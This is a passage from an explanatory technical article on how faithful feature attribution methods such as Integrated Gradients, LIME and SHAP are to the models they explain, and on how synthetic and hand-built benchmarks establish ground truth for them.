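# How faithful feature attribution methods must be before their outputs can be trusted

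## What does a feature attribution claim, and when is the claim faithful?

Feature attribution methods explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model. The model is a function, fitted to past data, that turns a list of inputs (features) into a number such as a probability. A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, each meant to measure how large a part that feature played in the output. Developers, auditors, doctors and lenders use these lists because nobody can tell why a deep neural network or a large ensemble of decision trees produced an output just by inspecting the model.

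Suppose a bank's model predicts the probability that an applicant will default on a loan. The model gives one applicant 0.31, compared with an average of 0.12 over all applicants, and the bank declines the loan. An attribution method divides the difference of 0.19 among the model's inputs: +0.11 for the amount requested, +0.09 for the number of open accounts, −0.03 for income and +0.02 for everything else.

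The +0.09 could mean several things. It could mean that the prediction would fall by 0.09 if the applicant had an average number of accounts. It could mean that the accounts are responsible for 0.09 of the gap under some rule for sharing credit among features that act together. Or it could mean only that people with many accounts tend to get less favourable predictions, because they also tend to ask for larger loans. For a given model, one of these statements can be true and the others false. An attribution is faithful to the extent that it is true of the model's behaviour, so we have to settle which of them the number means before we can judge whether it is faithful.

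### How the methods compute their scores

The simplest attribution for a model $f$ with input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the others stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced saliency maps of this kind for image classifiers. These maps highlight the areas of an image that bear on a given class. One backward pass through the network, as used in training, gives the gradient for every feature. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each feature's gradient by its value.

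A slope describes only the immediate surroundings of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-feature network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is 0, although the feature accounts for the whole of the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, accumulates slopes along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to $x$:

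$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \partial_i f(p_\alpha)\, d\alpha, \qquad p_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x$$

Here $p_\alpha$ is the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, and $\partial_i f$ is the slope for feature $i$. The baseline is a reference input that represents "feature absent", such as an all-black image. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

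LIME (short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no slopes and treats the model as a black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switch random parts of the input off, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches of an image. They run the model on each altered copy and then fit a simple formula $g$, usually a short weighted sum, to the results:

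$$\arg\min_g \; \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ records which of its features are on or off, $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets further from the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated formulas. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. For a model the players are features, and a value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Feature $i$ receives its average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can join:

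$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The sum runs over every subset, which makes exact computation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, according to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. SHAP, the family of methods that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, launched, gets round this with approximations. The best known, Kernel SHAP, is a LIME-style regression with a particular choice of weights, and Lundberg and Lee proved that with those weights the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if every on/off pattern enters the fit. Real runs use a sample of patterns.

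Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: they sum to the output (counting a constant term), they are zero for missing features, and a feature's score never drops when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This uniqueness holds only for a given choice of $v$, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that different choices produce many different Shapley values for the same model and input.

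### One model, two sets of scores

The function $f = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ outputs 3 at the input $(1,1,1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0,0,0)$. The three features can be switched from 0 to 1 in six different orders. Switching $x_1$ adds 1 to the output in every order. Switching $x_2$ adds 2 in the three orders where $x_3$ is already 1 and nothing in the other three, an average of 1, and the same holds for $x_3$. The Shapley values are therefore $(1,1,1)$. Integrated Gradients gives the same values, because the slope for $x_2$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input is $2\alpha$, and $\int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 1$, with the same calculation for $x_3$.

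We can instead remove one feature at a time. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 2. Setting either $x_2$ or $x_3$ to 0 makes the whole product 0 and lowers the output from 3 to 1. The scores are $(1,2,2)$, and gradient times input gives the same scores.

| Method | Question to which the scores are the answer | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | What does the feature add, on average over all orders of joining? | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
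| Integrated Gradients | How much output builds up through the feature as all three rise together from 0? | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Removing one feature | How far does the output fall if this feature alone goes to 0? | 1, 2, 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | How far would it fall if the slope at the input held all the way to 0? | 1, 2, 2 | 5 |

LIME can give either answer, depending on the width of its weighting kernel. If the fit uses every on/off pattern once and has no penalty, a wide kernel puts the coefficients of $x_2$ and $x_3$ near 1, while a kernel that counts only the closest copies pushes them towards 2.

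None of these results is a mistake. A score of 1 for $x_2$ is correct as a share of the total, but wrong as a prediction of what happens when $x_2$ goes to 0. The baseline matters as much as the method. With a baseline of $(0,1,0)$, both Shapley and Integrated Gradients give $(1,0,2)$, because $x_2$ no longer changes. The two methods can also disagree. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, while the Shapley value splits it equally. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

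Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue more generally, in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy and so requires a definite claim to assess. A list of scores alone does not supply one. A reader can take it as a prediction of how the output responds to changes in each feature, as a ranking of the features, or as a selection of the few that matter. Only the reader's use of the list determines which of these claims should be assessed.

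*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the claim specific by defining faithfulness with respect to a model, a stated family of interventions and a tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and the interventions must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. In the three-feature example, if the family is "set one feature to 0" and the tolerance is 0.5, the removal scores pass and the Shapley values fail, because they are off by 1 on $x_2$ and $x_3$. If the family is "set all three to 0", the Shapley values pass because they sum to the true fall of 3, while the removal scores fail because they sum to 5. The training requirement is more debatable, because a model's response to an unfamiliar input is still a fact about the model, but the requirement does bear on whether that fact is worth knowing.

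The tolerance also makes faithfulness a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so critics can always find an input on which it fails. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked for faithfulness to be graded, with a standard for when a method is "sufficiently faithful" for a given model, task or region of inputs.

### Convincing, or true? And true of what?

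Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and a plausible explanation can be entirely unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, reject the odd ones, and make better decisions, but none of the highlights would show how the model made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject human ratings and human-made labels of the "correct" evidence as tests of faithfulness, since people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when, for example, a judge relies on it to understand a prediction of reoffending.

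Explanations that are faithful but implausible are often the valuable ones. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion, a defect that an explanation tuned to please readers would have hidden. The finding is credible because "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class.

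More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared training objectives meant to improve a model's explanations, in a controlled setting with a planted shortcut. The shortcut was a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. The objectives that constrained attributions directly produced the most plausible explanations, but the largest drops in reliance on the shortcut came mainly from a different objective. More plausible explanations did not imply less use of the shortcut.

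People also confuse explaining the model with explaining the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a linear model trained to predict deaths among 25,535 participants in a US health survey from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP, which fills in absent features independently of the known ones, gave body mass index a score of 0. Conditional SHAP, which fills them in with values that usually accompany the known ones, gave it a substantial score because body mass index correlates with features the model does use. The conditional score correctly shows that knowing a person's body mass index changes the prediction one should expect, but it doesn't mean that the model uses body mass index.

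Chen and colleagues argue that interventional and conditional attributions suit different purposes. On peer-to-peer loan data, they reset hypothetical applicants' highest-ranked features to the average, and the predicted odds of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This nearly follows from the definition, because for a linear model the interventional score is exactly the change that resetting the feature produces. In their other test, they took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a sparse model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes, which is useful to a biologist who wants to know about the disease and may not care which of several equally good models training produced.

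An attribution is faithful in the strict sense when it is true to the model, and a lender's explanation of its own decision has to meet that standard. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance from data and predictions without access to the model, so its scores can only be true to the data.

### Why real data come without an answer key

A real loan application has no list of correct attribution scores to check against, partly because no list is correct until somebody fixes what the scores claim. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a practical difficulty that remains even then. If an attribution for a photograph of a butterfly highlights the leaf under it, the method may have gone wrong, or the model may really rely on leaves. Blanking out the highlighted pixels does not settle the question, since the model's output score may drop just because the model has never seen an image with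 holes in it.

Researchers therefore use proxies, such as deleting the top-ranked features and observing how the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions, may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and can lead to conclusions that vary across tasks and models. Narrow claims are easier to check. Although there is no reference value for how "important" income was, anyone with access to the model can test whether changing the income field changes the output.

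### Putting a yes-or-no question to an attribution

Narrow claims also let us define error rates. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) treat reading an attribution as running a test. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model that detects disease on X-rays uses a watermark in the corner of the image. The reader picks a threshold and answers "yes" if the absolute value of the watermark's score exceeds it. We can define "uses" to mean that changing the watermark within a stated range moves the model's output by at least a stated amount.

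Sensitivity and specificity describe the accuracy of such a test. Sensitivity is the share of cases where the feature matters that the test classifies correctly, and specificity is the same share for cases where the feature does not matter. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, so neither number is very informative without the other.

Guessing shows why. Suppose the reader ignores the attribution and says "yes" with probability $\tau$. The answer is "yes" in a share $\tau$ of the cases where the feature matters, and "no" in a share $1-\tau$ of the cases where it does not:

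$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} = \tau + (1 - \tau) = 1$$

Always answering "yes" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, so both sum to 1. A method that finds 95% of the features in use therefore does no better than guessing if its specificity is 5%. The attribution adds information to the extent that the sum exceeds 1. A sum well below 1 would also be informative, since the reader could reverse every answer. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems define sensitivity and specificity by the worst case over all models that the question might concern. This is much harsher than an average, because a test can do well on most models and still score 0 on the worst one.

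### What readers do with the scores

The hospital's question is typical of a search for shortcuts. The reader needs to know whether a feature's score is zero, and the exact size of the score hardly matters. Both sets of scores in the three-feature example would be good enough, since every feature the model uses gets a clearly positive score.

Stating the reasons for a decision requires more. Lenders in the United States who turn an applicant down must give the "principal reasons", and Shanklin and colleagues read that rule as requiring the reasons to be faithful to the model. The natural claim is that the named features account for most of the difference in the model's output between this applicant and a comparison applicant. A method that divides a total among the features suits this purpose, provided that the lender can say who the comparison applicant is and why they chose that comparison.

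An applicant who wants advice is asking which inputs to change in the future, and in which direction, to lower the predicted risk. If the output $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ were a risk score, setting $x_2$ to 0 would lower it by 2, which matches the removal score for $x_2$ but not its Shapley value. Setting both $x_2$ and $x_3$ to 0 would also lower it by 2, which matches the sum of their Shapley values, whereas their removal scores add up to 4.

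The Shapley values and the removal scores disagree even on ranking, which seems to be the least demanding use because only the order counts. The Shapley values tie the three features, while the removal scores place $x_2$ and $x_3$ ahead of $x_1$. An analyst with time to check only two of the three inputs for data errors would choose $x_2$ and $x_3$ based on the removal scores, but could not use the Shapley values to decide which two to check.

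## Can the rule that generated the data serve as ground truth?

Researchers can generate synthetic data to get reference values for testing an attribution method. They choose a distribution for the features and a rule that turns features into labels, then derive from the rule how much each feature contributes to each label. They train a model on the data, run the attribution method on the model, and compare the method's scores with the derived contributions.

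Suppose the rule is $y = 3x_1 + x_2$, the data also contain a feature $x_3$ that the rule doesn't use, and all three features average zero. For the input $(1, 2, 5)$, the contributions, measured from the average, are $(3, 2, 0)$. If the rule serves as ground truth, a method that returns roughly these scores gets a high mark. But the method has access only to the model, so the mark is fair only if the model also computes $3x_1 + x_2$. If the model learned something else, these scores are wrong for the model, and a faithful method will lose marks for returning different ones.

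### XAI-Bench and OpenXAI

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early suite of this kind, XAI-Bench. In most of its experiments, the features follow a multivariate normal distribution in which every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. The rules range from weighted sums to step functions and sums of cosines and exponentials. Because Liu and colleagues know the distribution, they can calculate a model's exact average output when only some of the feature values are known. On real data, that average must be estimated, often poorly, because few records share any given combination of values.

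They use these averages to compute the true Shapley values of the trained model, and they score each method by its correlation with them. This ground truth therefore describes whatever the model learned, not the labelling rule. For a neural network trained on a nonlinear rule with $\rho = 0.5$, SHAPR, an estimator of conditional SHAP, scored 0.93. Ordinary SHAP, which assumes independent features, scored 0.81, LIME 0.71 and random scores 0.00. SHAPR scored higher than ordinary SHAP in large part because the ground truth consists of conditional Shapley values, which SHAPR is designed to estimate. The library also offers interventional values, and ordinary SHAP would probably score higher than SHAPR against those.

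Correlation between features hurt most methods. Liu and colleagues also compared attributions with the change in output when one feature takes the values expected given the others. With a linear rule and independent features, most methods' attributions had a correlation above 0.9 with these changes. LIME's score fell by as much as 90% when the correlation between features, $\rho$, reached 0.99.

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, objected that models trained on earlier synthetic data might not follow the rule that generated it. Suppose the labels depend on features A and B, but A is correlated with C and B with D. A model can then be very accurate using C and D instead, and an attribution that correctly names C and D fails the benchmark. The objection applies to any benchmark that scores attributions against the rule, but not to XAI-Bench's Shapley score, because its ground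 truth comes from the model.

Their remedy is a data generator called SynthGauss, which produces well-separated clusters of points with independent features inside each cluster. Each cluster has its own random set of relevant features and random weights, which determine the labels there. They argue that an accurate model has to use the right features because no correlated features can substitute for them. They support this with a theorem that the most accurate model possible will rank the features as the labeling rule does, because any other model could gain accuracy by switching to the rule's ranking.

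The theorem guarantees less than it seems to. It covers only the most accurate model possible and doesn't limit how far a merely good model can depart from the rule. The features are also independent only within a cluster. To apply the right weights, a model must first identify a point's cluster, and the features that reveal the cluster may be ones that the cluster's own rule ignores. A method that compares the input with a baseline outside the cluster will correctly credit those features.

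The ground-truth scores that Agarwal and colleagues report compare attributions with the coefficients of a logistic regression, not with the rule that generated the data. A logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve. Its coefficients describe the model correctly, but using them as the answer key also determines which methods score best. A coefficient is a slope, so the plain gradient matches it by definition, and so does Integrated Gradients, which OpenXAI runs without the final multiplication by $x_i - x'_i$. Both got a rank correlation of 1.00 on home-equity loan applications. SHAP got 0.29, the same as gradient times input. SHAP and gradient times input multiply a slope by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline, so they measure contributions. The 0.29 shows that contributions and slopes rank features differently, not that SHAP misdescribed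 the model.

### Marking attributions against the rule itself

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, does use the rule as the key. Each of the data sets has 5,000 samples, 20 features and three classes. The rule computes a score for each class, adds some noise, and assigns the class with the highest result. The three tasks differ in their class scores:

- **Linear:** three weighted sums of the first five features.
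- **Sparse:** $\sin x_0 + x_1^2$, $\;x_2x_3 + x_4\;$ and $\;\cos(x_0 + x_1) + x_3^2$.
- **Interaction:** $x_0x_1 + x_2$, $\;x_3x_4 + x_5\;$ and $\;x_0x_3 + x_1x_4$.

The other 14 or 15 features are noise. To build the answer key, Katakam takes the slope of the rule's score with respect to each feature, multiplies it by the feature's distance from its average, drops the sign and scales the results to add up to 1. Katakam then trains a neural network on each task and runs the whole procedure with four random seeds.

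The paper also introduces AGOP-IxG, a version of gradient times input that filters the gradient first. The filter gives more weight to the directions in which the network's gradients are largest over the training data and discards the rest of each new gradient. The table shows the average rank correlation with the key (higher is better) and the share of the total score that went to noise features (lower is better).

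| Method | Linear: correlation | Linear: noise share | Sparse: correlation | Sparse: noise share | Interaction: correlation | Interaction: noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
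| LIME | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

LIME does well when the rule is linear, like LIME's own formula, and badly otherwise. On the linear task, it also found the top five features more accurately than any other method, getting 92% of them right. On the other two tasks, no method found much more than half of the top features.

The rank correlations understate how well the methods did, because 15 of the 20 true scores in the linear task are exactly zero and so tie with each other. A method that gives those features tiny but unequal scores can't exceed a correlation of about 0.76, even if it ranks the five real features perfectly. AGOP-IxG's 0.71 is close to that ceiling. The ceiling is probably lower in the other two tasks, where each class score involves only two to four features. The noise shares don't have this problem, and they are high. On the interaction task, SHAP gave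 half of its total to features the rule doesn't use.

### Did the network learn the rule?

If the network ignored the noise features, an attribution method that gave them half of the credit would be badly wrong. Katakam offers two reasons to think that the networks follow the rules that generated the data. The networks were accurate on new data (92% on the linear task, 85% on the sparse one and 84% on the interaction one). The scores also cover only the cases that the networks classified correctly, since a network may have used other features in the cases it got wrong.

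However, the networks also classified 100% of their training data correctly. Labelling noise changed some of the labels, so the rule alone would get those cases wrong. The networks must therefore have learned something besides the rule, and the noise features are an obvious way to tell individual training cases apart.

If the network had computed the linear rule on the linear task, gradient times input would have matched the answer key and given the noise features nothing. Instead, it gave them 30%. Gradient times input is simple arithmetic on the network's slopes, so most of that 30% probably reflects the network rather than an error in the method. The same reasoning casts doubt on AGOP-IxG, the top-scoring method, because its filter removes slopes that are unusual in the training data. If the network really has those slopes, removing them brings the scores closer to the rule and further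 from the network.

Even a perfectly accurate network could differ from the rule, because labels determine only which class scores highest. A network could add five times a noise feature to all three class scores without changing any prediction. That feature would dominate the gradient of every class score, and a faithful attribution of any of those scores would have to reflect that.

The key also favours slope times value over the Shapley value. The two divide the credit differently when a class score adds a single feature to a product, as they did for $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, so SHAP would lose marks here even on a network that had learned the rule exactly. The benchmark therefore can't show how much of SHAP's noise share comes from SHAP's own errors, and its ranking of the methods reflects closeness to the rule more than faithfulness to the network.

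### Shapes on "Where's Waldo?" backgrounds

Images allow a cruder but safer answer key that marks only the region containing the evidence. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, randomly varying each shape's colour, size, angle and position. The task is to name which of the six kinds of shape is present, and the key is the shape's pixels.

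A model may rely on the background of an ordinary photograph, so an outline of the object isn't reliable ground truth. Domeniconi and colleagues drew the backgrounds for all six classes from the same distribution and used different backgrounds for training and testing. Their networks reached about 99% accuracy on the test images, which they could not have done by memorising backgrounds. The researchers conclude that the networks relied on the shape and that any attribution to the background is "definitely an error". They then used this ground truth mainly to check other measures of attribution quality. Average Drop, a popular measure of how much confidence a network loses when it receives only the highlighted parts of an image, agreed with it least.

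This design is much better protected than the tabular one, because the accuracy is near perfect and the background can't predict the label. The conclusion about errors still goes too far, because a feature can be useful to the model without carrying any information about the label. A shape is visible only by its contrast with its surroundings, so a network that detects edges has to respond to background pixels next to the shape.

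### A useful feature that predicts nothing

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows how this happens with two features. The label $z$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability. The first feature is the label plus noise, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and the second is the noise alone, $x_2 = \eta$. Knowing only $x_1$ helps predict the label, though the noise causes mistakes, while knowing only $x_2$ leaves the odds at 50–50. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the label perfectly, because $z + \eta - \eta = z$. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because the model uses it to cancel noise.

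Suppose $z = -1$ and $\eta = 3$. Then $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, and the model outputs $-1$. The value of $x_1$ alone would have indicated the wrong class. The scores below assume a zero baseline and normally distributed noise with a variance of 4.

| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients | 2 | −3 |
| Conditional SHAP | −0.27 | −0.73 |
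| Covariance of the feature with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

Interventional SHAP gives $x_2$ the larger score. This is correct about the model, since resetting $x_2$ to zero changes the output from $-1$ to $2$ and reverses the prediction, but it is misleading about the label, because $x_2$ has no association with $z$. Conditional SHAP, which is supposed to be true to the data, also credits $x_2$, because $x_2$ becomes highly informative once $x_1$ is known. Only the covariance gives $x_2$ a score of zero, since $\eta$ varies independently of $z$.

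Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a more general version, in which both features contain noise and the two noises have correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. The best linear classifier gives the features weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

so the suppressor's weight is non-zero whenever the noises are correlated. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both kinds of SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score in that case. Keeping only the top-ranked features is no remedy, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. Tests that remove a feature and measure the loss of accuracy credit the suppressor too, which matters because many researchers use such tests to check faithfulness. The methods that give it exactly zero, such as the covariance, all draw on the statistics of the data as well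 as on the model.

### How far do suppressors lower the scores?

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Under this definition, it is an error to credit a suppressor, a feature that improves predictions without being associated with the label itself. The paper gives the example of a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, used to diagnose a disease that is equally common in both. A model diagnoses better if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, but a clinician who finds that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that the disease is related to sex.

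One benchmark tests attribution methods on linear classifiers trained on small synthetic images. Each image combines a class-specific pattern, a distracting pattern unrelated to the class, and noise. Most of the methods tested, including SHAP and LIME, could not distinguish the informative pixels from suppressors, which are pixels that contain the distracting pattern but not the class-specific one.

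*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to neural networks. Its images contain T-shaped and L-shaped Tetris blocks, and the ground truth is the set of pixels in the blocks. In the simplest task, each image has either a T in one corner or an L in the opposite corner. In others, the shapes move and rotate, or the class depends on whether the two shapes have the same or opposite brightness. The backgrounds are independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels correlated, so background pixels next to a shape become suppressors, which a network can use to estimate the noise that covers the shape.

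Clark and colleagues tested 16 methods, using only networks with at least 80% accuracy and only images that the networks classified correctly. One of their measures, the share of the total attribution that falls on the shapes, doesn't penalise a network for using just part of a shape. Smoothed backgrounds lowered the scores in most cases, and no method was best throughout. Different kinds of network produced very different attributions on the same task.

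In their tests with smoothed backgrounds, a filter that only marks the edges in an image outperformed nearly all the attribution methods, both when the shapes moved and rotated and when the class depended on relative brightness. The filter produces the same map whatever the network does, so it can't be a faithful account of any particular network. A high score on this benchmark is therefore not evidence of faithfulness to the model. A low score is not clear evidence of unfaithfulness either, because if a network uses background pixels to cancel noise, a faithful attribution should include them. A network with 80% accuracy may also depart from the key in other ways.

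### Removing the suppressor's credit

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that features should sometimes get credit for working together, but they want to prevent suppressors from getting any. In their main example a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose $G$ to find out whether the patient has diabetes ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$). The patient has eaten breakfast with a carbohydrate content of $C$, and

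$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise}.$$

The probability of diabetes is roughly two-thirds given a reading of 135 and a carbohydrate content of 60. It falls below 1% if the carbohydrate content is 100, because the breakfast already explains the high reading. Shapley values based on these probabilities therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, and a careless reader could conclude that it protects against diabetes.

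The trouble arises because the calculation treats the glucose reading as an observation. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in the population, but they become related among people with the same reading. Martin and Haufe replace the observation with an intervention. When they assess one feature, they ask what it would tell us about the label if somebody had set the other features from outside:

$$I_{\mathrm{do}(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, \mathrm{do}(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S)]$$

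Here $S$ is a set of other features, and $\mathrm{do}(S)$ means setting their values by intervention. They then average this quantity over all sets $S$ with the usual Shapley weights. An artificially set glucose level provides no information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast and diabetes remain unrelated and breakfast gets a score of exactly zero. Knowing about the breakfast still makes the glucose reading more informative, but glucose gets all the credit for that.

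In a second simulated example, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, and the new values reversed this. On real measurements of eight proteins, ordinary Shapley values gave a mixed or negative score to one protein that had a slight positive association with the target when considered alone. The new values preserved that association.

The calculation needs a correct diagram of what causes what, with no hidden common causes, and drawing one usually takes expert knowledge. It also requires two new predictive models for every feature and every set $S$, so it becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Most importantly for faithfulness, the formula contains the label $Y$ but not the deployed model $f$, so it still assigns breakfast zero even if a hospital's model subtracts $0.4\,C$ from the glucose reading.

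### The case for truth about the model

Agarwal and colleagues hold that an attribution should explain the model's behaviour, not the data's. Domeniconi and colleagues agree, and give the example of a model that detects tumours by a small cross on the X-ray, where the correct map highlights the cross. On this view, the score for $x_2$ in $x_1 - x_2$ is not a false positive. Liu and colleagues accept both aims and repeat Chen and colleagues' advice to use interventional values to explain the model and conditional values to explain the data.

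In the blood-marker example, a researcher who wants to know whether the disease is related to sex needs a method that gives sex a score of zero. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses the patient's sex needs a nonzero score, because the model would give some patients a different diagnosis if their recorded sex changed. A method that passed the suppressor benchmarks would mislead the auditor by giving sex a score of zero.

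Wilming and colleagues are right that people often read "important to the model" as "related to the disease", and a developer who provides attributions should expect this. But the mistake is in what people infer from the score, and giving $x_2$ a score of zero would correct it only by making the score wrong about the model. An auditor needs ground truth based on the function the model actually computes, which researchers can establish by writing the model by hand or by intervening on it directly.

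## Can ground truth be taken from the model itself?

Well-designed data can't guarantee a correct ground truth for which features a model uses, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show with a small example in *AttributionLab*. They trained a network on just two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other had a circle in the centre and another at the lower right edge. Each object identifies its image's class, so a ground truth based on the data would mark both objects in each image. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when only the edge objects remained. With only the central objects, it got one image right and one wrong, no better than guessing, so it had not learned to use them.

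### A network that counts colours

Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a network's weights themselves. The network names the colour that covers the most pixels in an image with four coloured patches on a dark grey background. It consists of ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Three of these units can check whether a whole number $x$ exceeds $i$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

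The result is 1 if $x$ is larger than $i$ and 0 if not. Subtracting $I_{>N}$ from $I_{>N-1}$ gives a detector $I_N$ that responds only to the number $N$. A pixel's colour is three whole numbers, for red, green and blue, so three detectors can recognise a colour:

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

The detectors sum to 3 only if all three numbers match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour and turn the counts into probabilities. The answer key therefore gives +1 to each pixel of the winning colour, −1 to each pixel of another patch colour because it adds to a competing colour's count, and 0 to the background.

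Zhang and colleagues set a pass mark, which is rare in this literature. They measure what share of the attribution falls on relevant pixels and how fully it covers those pixels, and combine the two into an F1 score. A method fails if it scores below 0.5 on any network of a kind it is supposed to handle. One failure refutes a claim of general faithfulness, but a pass proves little, since the method might fail on the next network. They don't explain why they chose 0.5 rather than, say, 0.9.

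Whether a method passed depended heavily on its settings:

- **LIME** scores patches of an image, so its result depends on how software divides the image into patches. It passed at 0.5 and at a stricter 0.6 with SAM, a large segmentation model. With the Quickshift algorithm it failed at 0.6, and with an older algorithm it failed at 0.5.
- **DeepSHAP**, a version of SHAP for neural networks, passed when Zhang and colleagues ignored the signs of its scores. It failed on positive and negative pixels separately, because it often confused pixels that helped the winning colour with pixels that hurt it.
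- **Integrated Gradients** passed with the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), as its baseline. It failed with black, (0, 0, 0), which looks almost the same and is a common default.

The last failure may reflect a mismatch in baselines. Zhang and colleagues built the network to respond unpredictably to any colour outside its list, and black is not on the list. Changing the background from black to dark grey therefore changes the network's output, so a method that measures from black should give the background some credit. The key gives it none because the key measures from dark grey. Zhang and colleagues also ran DeepSHAP with a black baseline and report no run with a dark grey one, so the baseline may account for some of its sign errors too.

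### Unit tests for attributions

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is a larger collection of networks with hand-set weights. Each network has one simple behaviour and serves as a unit test, the programmers' term for a small, isolated check.

One test concerns interaction. Lee and colleagues give the example of a credit score in which the weight of an applicant's salary depends on whether the applicant is young or old. Suppose salary $x$ has a weight of 1 when the age category $c$ is 0 and a weight of 3 when $c$ is 1. For an applicant with $x = 2$ and $c = 1$, the output is 6. Lee and colleagues derive the expected attributions by resetting features to a baseline of zero in a fixed order:

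1. Set $x$ to 0. The output falls from 6 to 0, so salary gets 6.
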